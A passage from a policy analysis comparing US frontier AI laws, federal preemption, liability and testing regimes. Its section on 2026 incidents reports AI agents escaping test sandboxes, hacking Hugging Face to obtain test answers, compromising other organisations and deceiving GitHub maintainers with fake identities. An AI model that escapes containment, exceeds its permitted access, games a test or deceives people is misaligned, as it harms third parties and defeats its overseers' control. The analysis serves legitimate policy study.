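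In return, for three years states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said this would displace California's training data law and part of its watermark law, and that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". DLA Piper also wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws.

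Bullock expected courts to go further, which shows a problem with separating development from use. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law prevented states from regulating slaughterhouses. California argued that it was regulating sales, but the court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state law on what chatbots may tell children could count as a rule on development if a company could comply only by changing how it trained the model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas ban on developing AI meant to produce child sexual abuse material.

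The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake", and the group advertised against it in Trahan's state. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

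Eight days after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5. Bullock writes that in practice this meant withdrawing the model from the public altogether. Commerce may have been right about the danger, but without such a law, it used rules not designed for AI models, and Anthropic had no hearing.

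### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duty:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years must publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and have a yearly audit.
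- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending must also retain a licensed verifier, which can see unredacted records at any time.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the verifiers. Penalties could reach $1 million per day for each violation, so a developer that went 30 days without a required framework could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

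The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which should prevent a repeat of the improvised action against Fable 5.

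SB 1047 had no emergency power of this kind. But a developer would face such an order only if disaster were close. The summary describes no similar consequence if a verifier finds that safeguards are merely inadequate.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control, and the summary does not limit this to cases where someone was hurt. The Act would therefore probably have required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not require.

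Preemption would be narrower than in the June draft. States could not add their own transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties for developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models. They would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that deploy AI, and laws protecting minors. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and enforce the federal duties. Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, though he still wanted some flaws fixed.

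LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day Obernolte introduced it and lists no later action.

### The Senate talks and the autumn drafts

Senators were meanwhile discussing a proposal closer to SB 1047. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on September 11 that Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States would be unable to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. A year earlier, Cruz had tried to stop states from regulating AI without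 creating any federal duty to replace their rules.

By September 29 the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Cruz also blocked a separate bill for 45-day access to models before release.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published her own framework on October 7. In a September post on X, reported by Rozen, she had said that meaningful legislation would require scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help develop biological or nuclear weapons. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) responded in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*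 that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it preempted state law.

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let evaluators work without a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had proposed a stricter framework in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) says that framework would have let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed a test, much as aviation regulators can with aircraft. Safety advocates criticized the October draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state law was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

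Trahan published an updated summary of the FRONTIER Act on November 19, after the midterm elections, and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Other House Democrats were preparing bills that combined independent testing with liability. As of early December 2026, none of these plans had become law. SB 53 remained in force, and the federal government had only the voluntary promises in the White House Accord.

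### Did the critics back what they had asked for?

The FRONTIER Act contains several ideas that critics of SB 1047 had offered as alternatives. Its licensed verifiers resemble the private certifiers in Dean Ball's plan, except that the largest developers must use them and get no immunity in return. Its spending tests follow a proposal by Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, although the bill also keeps a computing threshold. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's bill on private certification, endorsed the FRONTIER Act. So did Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, who liked that it left everyone outside the frontier alone.

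OpenAI's position has changed the most. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 and supported a federal bill that would have kept testing voluntary. In March 2025 it asked the White House to relieve developers of state AI rules if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. By June 2026 it was proposing compulsory federal evaluation before release, yearly audits and incident reporting.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised the California, New York and Illinois laws on OpenAI's behalf and called many provisions of the Obernolte-Trahan draft "worthy of support". Lehane wants Congress to adopt what the states have agreed on, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Until then, states can create a national standard in practice by copying one another.

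OpenAI still asks for less than the strictest federal plans do. Khan, who examined its June blueprint provision by provision, points out that CAISI, the federal evaluator, could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A slow or underfunded CAISI would therefore not delay releases. The blueprint would also preempt state laws on the same risks.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had early doubts about SB 1047, argued against the moratorium on state AI laws in the New York Times in June 2025. He called it too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

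Others put preemption ahead of the standard. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had urged senators to pass the moratorium. Thierer told Congress that it could pass either a moratorium or a more specific preemption law, and could consider light federal rules on transparency or liability at the same time. In its roadmap, a16z called for federal testing and a short label for models, and the June draft would have funded the testing generously. But neither a16z nor OpenAI is on Trahan's published list of supporters for the FRONTIER Act, though their absence does not prove that either company opposed it.

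Political spending is also hard to reconcile with a wish for federal safety rules. Built In notes that prominent AI companies have formed super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, to elect candidates who might stop or reshape AI bills. Leading the Future, the best known of them, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It says it wants a single national framework, and an affiliated group announced a $10 million campaign for one.

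Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Some of the advertisements attacked him over an old job at the data company Palantir, not over AI. Defeating the author of a state safety law does nothing to bring about a federal one. Brockman gave the money personally, so it does not necessarily represent OpenAI's position, and by July 2026 OpenAI was praising the RAISE Act.

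On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules.

### The cost of many laws and the risk of none

States pass more AI laws than Congress does. Perault and Ramaswamy counted more than 100 in 2024, when Congress passed none, and Thierer counted over 1,000 pending bills in 2025. But these totals include measures on deepfakes, insurance and school policy, most of which impose no requirements on frontier developers.

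The evidence that differing state laws are very costly is weaker than the frequency of the complaint suggests. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study finding that small companies' profits fell by 12 percent after Europe's privacy law, compared with less than 5 percent for large ones. That law was a single rule for the whole European Union, so the study measures the cost of regulation rather than the added cost of laws that differ from place to place. They also cite an estimate that one Californian bill might cost local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but the same estimate would apply if Congress had passed an identical bill.

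American privacy law offers a closer comparison. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally sides with the industry, projected that differing state privacy laws could cost over $1 trillion in ten years if all fifty states passed one. Rules on hiring software or chatbots could create similar costs, since many states are active in these areas and define their terms differently.

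State laws on frontier models have not become a conflicting patchwork. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. A developer could satisfy much of the three frontier laws by publishing one framework, hiring one auditor and meeting the shortest reporting deadline. This would cost little compared with training a frontier model. The cost would rise if twenty more states passed laws with conflicting definitions, so companies have a reasonable interest in preventing that.

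Preempting state laws without a working federal standard has gone badly before. In 2004 a federal banking regulator exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending and did not impose equally strict rules of its own. Researchers led by Lei Ding later found that, in states with strong laws, loans from the exempted banks became riskier relative to loans from lenders still bound by those laws. The 2008 crisis had many causes, but states had seen this problem early and had lost the power to act on it.

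Khan thinks an AI law could create a similar gap because Congress can end a state law on the day the president signs a bill, while the federal replacement may need definitions, tests and auditors that do not exist yet. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later officials still had not settled on a definition of an incident that companies must report. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its main rules. Its basic duty to publish a framework would not depend on those rules, but minimum standards and licensed verifiers would.

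Courts could also create a gap. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act, points out that the bill doesn't make its preemption of state laws depend on its federal duties surviving. If a court held that compulsory safety reports violated the First Amendment, states could still be permanently barred from passing their own laws. Such a holding is plausible, since a federal appeals court has already ruled against California's reporting law for social media companies.

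A federal standard that works at first may not be enough later. Bullock's main objection to the June draft was that it would have blocked whatever states might do from 2027 through 2029, when the risks may be larger and voters more worried. The FRONTIER Act has no end date, though one would help only if Congress would otherwise forget to reconsider the standard.

Careful drafting could remove most of these risks. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Congress could also end preemption if a court strikes down the federal duties. A more cautious Congress could set a federal minimum and let states go beyond it, as federal medical privacy rules do. Developers would then lose the uniformity they want most, but states could still act if Congress set the minimum too low.

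## How do the alternatives compare on coverage and enforceability?

The table compares these policies with SB 1047 as the legislature passed it. It leaves out a federal rule because Congress could enact most of these policies nationally, which would change who decides but not what a policy requires. "Disclosure" refers to SB 53, and "private auditing" refers to Ball's plan.

| Policy | Who has duties | Harms it reaches | Before or after harm | Who enforces it | What the enforcer must prove | Largest penalty | In force? |
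|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage, comparable harms | Duties before, fines mostly after | California's attorney general | A breach, and for a fine also harm or an imminent threat | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | No, vetoed |
| Existing law | Everyone | Fraud, hacking, discrimination, deception | After | Prosecutors, FTC, state attorneys general | The offense, often including intent | 20 years in prison for most wire fraud; for companies, a fine per violation | Yes |
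| Harm-specific laws | People who post banned material, platforms, chatbot operators | Only the harms they name | Mostly after | Prosecutors, FTC, states, some private plaintiffs | The specific act | For sexual deepfakes, three years in prison, or $53,088 per violation for a platform | Yes |
| Liability | Anyone who carelessly injures others or sells a defective product | Injury and property damage, but often not purely financial loss | After | Injured people, in court | Usually a duty, a breach, causation and damage | No fixed limit, but a bankrupt company cannot pay | Yes |
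| Public testing | Nobody | Whatever the testers measure, mainly hacking and weapons | Ideally before | Nobody | Nothing | None | Yes, in the US and UK |
| Disclosure | Developers above 10^26 operations, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | Before | California's attorney general | A missing report, misleading statement or broken promise | $1 million per violation | Yes, in California |
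| Private auditing | Developers that opt in | Whatever the certifier's standards cover | Before | Private certifiers, under a commission | A failure to meet the standards | Loss of the certificate and its immunity | No, though Illinois has enacted compulsory audits |
| Societal defenses | DNA suppliers, software makers, banks | Attacks that need materials, weak software or a payment | Before or during | Depends on the sector | Depends on the rule | For the DNA policy, loss of federal funding | Partly |

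SB 1047, SB 53 and consumer law set penalties differently. For a developer that spends $500 million on the computing power for one model, a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost $50 million, while a violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million. Florida's consumer suit against OpenAI seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted 100,000 violations, the penalty could reach $1 billion. Ordinary consumer law could therefore cost the developer more than either frontier AI bill, although nobody knows in advance how many violations a court will count.

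### Mass fraud by a user

Existing law clearly applies to a swindler who runs 10,000 voice-cloning frauds, as long as investigators can find them. It rarely applies to the developer. Just Security explains that assisting or conspiring in a crime requires deliberate participation, so carelessness, or even knowledge of the crime, is not enough for guilt.

SB 1047 would have added almost nothing. If each victim lost $8,000, the 10,000 frauds would total $80 million, and reaching the bill's $500 million threshold would take 62,500 frauds. Even then, the bill counted such losses only if the model had acted with little human oversight, which excludes schemes run by a person. SB 53 has a higher threshold and requires the damage to come from a single incident.

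A narrow law could easily extend the FTC's impersonation rule to scammers who clone a relative's voice, which the rule does not cover now, but the same overworked investigators would have to enforce it. Victims could sue the developer, but courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, and under a16z's presumption victims would usually have to pursue the swindler instead. CAISI could test how much a model helps with fraud, but it has concentrated on national security. A private certifier could require developers to look for accounts that place thousands of similar calls. That would help a great deal, but Ball's plan would also stop victims from suing a certified developer over ordinary carelessness.

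Banks may be the best place to add a duty. Since October 2024, Britain has required them to reimburse most people whom scammers trick into sending a domestic payment, up to £85,000, with the sender's and recipient's banks splitting the cost. A bank that has to pay for fraud has a reason to hold a suspicious transfer, regardless of which AI model the scammer used to clone a voice.

### A chatbot that harms a teenager

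The critics' preferred policies also do better than SB 1047 when a chatbot harms a teenager. One death is far below the mass casualties that SB 1047 required, or the more than 50 deaths or serious injuries that SB 53 requires. But parents and nine states are suing OpenAI under existing law, and California has a law on companion chatbots.

Florida's complaint suggests how broadly general law can apply. Its ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for allegedly reckless and willful conduct.

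The weakness of these policies is that most suits begin after a child has been hurt. California's rules on suicide protocols apply earlier, but they need testers, either at CAISI or among legally protected outside researchers. Private certification might leave the family worse off if a court treated the teenager's conversations as "misuse". Societal defenses can do little beyond checking ages and helping parents.

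Lofgren was right that SB 1047 ignored harms people were already suffering. But one law does not have to address every harm, and Wiener was right that other bills could address these. SB 1047 would not have prevented California from also passing its chatbot law.

### A biological weapon and an open-weight model

American law already makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon or attempt to, punishable by up to life in prison. Police can therefore act before an attack, but only if they learn of the plan. If the attacker runs a model on a private computer, no company has a record of what they asked it.

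Most of the other alternatives are also weak here. Lawsuits come after an attack, CAISI cannot stop a release, SB 53 allows a release if the company's own framework allows it, and a foreign company has little reason to seek a private certificate.

SB 1047 is the only policy in the table that would have forbidden the release itself. Brookings argued that this mattered only where negligence law did not already require the same care. In practice the difference could be large, because the attorney general could have sought an injunction before anyone was hurt, while a family can sue only after the harm has happened.

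The bill still had two serious gaps. It would not have covered small models, such as a specialized biology model that cost $20 million to train, as Newsom feared. Its thresholds were also high even for large models. CSIS notes that in May 2026 Epoch AI's estimates put only three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers often keep secret how much compute they used. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on models above 10^25 operations and lets the European Commission's AI Office add a smaller model that it considers dangerous, which answers Newsom's objection better than having no law.

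The second gap was foreign developers. California could have imposed duties on a company in Beijing but would have had great trouble collecting a fine from it. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to check on customers who might be training a covered model, so a foreign developer that rented American computers might have been discovered, but one that trained its model at home would not have been.

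Screening DNA orders covers an attacker who used a Chinese model, but only if the attacker needs to buy DNA and every supplier screens its orders. A rule on model releases applies only to developers who obey American law, but it covers attackers who use their models and get materials some other way. Each policy covers much of what the other misses, so it makes little sense to treat them as rivals.

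### The agents that broke out in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents left test environments at several companies and entered other organizations' systems. The best-known case became public on July 16, when Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous agent. On July 21, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off. They escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, apparently without being told to do either.

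Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that three Anthropic models had compromised systems at three organizations, and by late September the company had disclosed a fourth case. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), these incidents were less serious and began with human error. Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm, had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a similar case at Meta, in which a model that was supposed to attack a fictitious company broke into a real one with the same name during a test that Irregular helped run.

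The developers were poor at noticing incidents. OpenAI's staff did not realize that their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a note by lawyers at Ballard Spahr, reports that two of Anthropic's three victims had noticed nothing either. A company cannot report an incident it does not know about, so any reporting law also needs a duty to monitor.

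### Which laws applied

Pho reports that officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Arnold and Llerena point out that New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same words. Because nobody was injured, the only category that might fit is a model deceiving its developer, and they doubt that the agents' behavior showed the required increase in catastrophic risk. They object that a company often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or raised the risk until someone has investigated it, and reports are meant to start that investigation.

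Hacking law is another candidate. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without permission, but no court has decided whose intent counts when an AI system does the hacking. Cohen and colleagues point to a provision on recklessly causing damage, which might cover a company that switches off a model's safeguards and leaves it with internet access. They cite the 1991 decision that upheld Robert Morris's conviction for releasing a program that spread through university and military computers and did more damage than he intended.

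The weak point in this argument is intent. The provision it relies on requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access itself must be intentional. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI apparently meant its agents to stay inside a test. Prosecutors could more easily prove intent against a company that knew its agents had already escaped and let them continue.

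The same question arises under California's hacking law in a suit that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed against OpenAI on September 29 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group also relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". The group must still show that OpenAI *knowingly* gained or caused access. It seeks an injunction but no damages, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

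The nonprofit's claim is also harder to make because it was not the victim. It says its staff lost dozens of hours briefing officials and the public about the incident. Hugging Face has the more obvious claim but had not sued. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for the agents' complete records and $100 million worth of computing power, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither. Liability depends on someone choosing to sue, and a smaller company may not want a long lawsuit against one of the most powerful firms in its industry.

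A victim suing for negligence would have to show that the developer failed to guard against foreseeable harm. Legal experts told the Independent Tribune for *When AI goes rogue* that this would become easier as such incidents became more frequent. After July 2026, a developer can hardly argue that it could not have foreseen an agent leaving a test.

None of the new laws on specific harms fits these events. The voluntary policies had mixed results. Public testers found more cases. The UK AI Security Institute reported models that created fake identities on the software platform GitHub and deceived project maintainers there, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). But Irregular's part in the other incidents weakens the case for relying on private evaluators, because an outside tester can cause an escape as well as detect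 one. Hugging Face's own security staff, an ordinary societal defense, made the first public disclosure.

### What SB 1047 would have changed

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, and the dates suggest that a report could have been useful. According to the nonprofit's complaint, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, agents first reached the internet by May 26, and OpenAI took the software they had compromised offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents attacked Hugging Face on July 10 and 11. If OpenAI understood on July 5 what had happened, SB 1047's 72-hour deadline would have required it to report the first escape to the attorney general by July 8, two days before the second escape did any harm, though the attorney general might not have acted in that time.

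SB 1047 required a report only if an incident raised the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that agents looking for test answers do not increase the risk of mass casualties. The ban on unreasonably risky releases would not have helped, because the bill expressly allowed a developer to use a dangerous model for training and evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. The duties to secure the model and prepare a way to shut it down applied before training began, so a court might have found that OpenAI breached them, and the theft of credentials might have met the condition for a fine. The bill's drafters, like most of its critics, treated release as the main point of danger.

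### How the authorities responded

American officials have mostly used laws on deception and nuisance. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement misleadingly says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which escaped during an internal test. On September 28, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, which would amount to a pre-deployment rule made by a judge.

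California then sued OpenAI on November 16. Farrell (2026) reports in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay financial penalties. OpenAI complained that the state had singled it out when other developers had faced similar problems. That is a fair point given what Anthropic and Meta disclosed, but OpenAI's case was more serious. The FTC is still investigating, and federal guidance on containing agents remains voluntary.

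The European Commission first talked to OpenAI and Anthropic, as ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported on August 1. In October it sent both companies formal requests for information. The AI Office had judged the documents they disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

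The EU has the larger penalty, up to 3 percent of annual sales, or $600 million for the $20 billion company in the earlier example. The voluntary code that accompanies the AI Act also calls for earlier warning. CSIS reports that the code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is injured. But the act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the act covers a model still in testing. The Commission might answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Its enforcement powers also began on August 2, after the break-in at Hugging Face, although the duties themselves had already applied for a year.

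Frontier AI laws in Europe and the United States therefore have a similar gap, because they deal mainly with products and the agents did their damage before they became products.

### What a federal rule would change

A federal law like the FRONTIER Act would make little difference to the fraud and teenager cases, because that act leaves states their general laws and their rules protecting minors. It would matter more for the biological and agent cases, where the federal government has classified intelligence, export controls and a way to negotiate with other countries. The administration already influences releases informally. According to Lawfare, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, at the government's request. But delaying a release does not contain a model during its developer's own tests, so Congress would have to choose its requirements as carefully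 as any state.

### Policies that need each other

Testing and outside investigation produce the evidence that liability and disclosure depend on. In the suit over Hugging Face, much of the complaint's account comes from OpenAI's technical report and a separate report by METR, both published on August 26. Without them, the plaintiff would have known little beyond the fact that a break-in had occurred. SB 53 would not have provided these details even if it had applied because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. They want officials to have investigative powers and to use outside auditors to establish what happened. A reporting law would then produce the facts that courts and legislators need.

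Testing also creates danger, as the summer's incidents showed. If governments want more tests of hacking ability, they should set rules for the test environments and apply them to outside evaluators as well as developers.

### Policies that work against each other

A cap on damages weakens insurance as well as deterrence. If a disaster caused $100 billion in damage and liability were capped at $1 billion, for example, the developer would have no reason to buy more than $1 billion of insurance, and the insurer would have no money at stake in preventing the other $99 billion. A cap would also make the immunity in Ball's plan less attractive, so a16z will have trouble getting both low liability and a market in which developers accept oversight to escape liability.

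Liability can also discourage candor. OpenAI published a detailed report that a plaintiff used a month later, and a company that said less might have faced a weaker complaint. Arnold and Llerena make a related point about disclosure. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and no law sets a minimum standard for them, it has a reason to assess less. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons before switching off any safeguard, because a documented analysis can be a defense against a charge of recklessness. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore improve internal records, but it gives a company no reason to publish them.

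American aviation law offers a partial solution. It keeps the official crash investigators' conclusions out of damages suits but lets plaintiffs use the facts the investigators collect. Legislators could protect incident reports in a similar way while leaving victims free to sue over the incident itself. They should not extend this protection to companies that hide an incident or report it late.

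### The September letter and the case against binding standards

On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations wrote to the leaders of the Senate to ask for binding rules. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), has signatories as different as Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, signed as an individual. It makes three main demands:

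- The government, not AI companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should examine models and the way companies develop them, whether or not the companies agree.
- Federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed.

The signatories argue that voluntary commitments cover only what companies agree to. The summer's events support this argument, since the public learned about the break-ins from the victims and from developers that chose to disclose them. The FRONTIER Act as written is incompatible with the signatories' third demand because it would stop states from adding their own reporting and auditing duties for frontier developers.

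Critics reply that binding standards would write immature science into law. Lofgren made this argument about testing in 2024, and Anthropic made it about safety methods when it asked California to judge outcomes instead of enforcing detailed rules. It is a strong argument against a statute that sets, for example, the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, because that score would rest on methods that officials are still revising.

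The argument is much weaker against rules on how companies contain their agents. The failures of 2026 had straightforward causes: test environments had a route to the internet, developers missed what their agents were doing, and OpenAI apparently resumed its tests two days after shutting down compromised software. Congress could require the steps in the existing federal guidance, such as checking containment before restarting a test, without deciding how to measure uplift.

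The letter does not separate these two kinds of standard or name the agency that would write them. The choice of agency matters because CAISI is short of money and stable leadership. Arnold and Llerena suggest giving officials narrow authority to revise what companies must report as the technology changes, which would meet much of the critics' objection. But an agency can take years to write a rule, as the delay over cyberattack reporting shows. Congress would do better to put the basic duties on containment and reporting in the statute, with a starting date, and let an agency set and revise the dangerous-capability thresholds.
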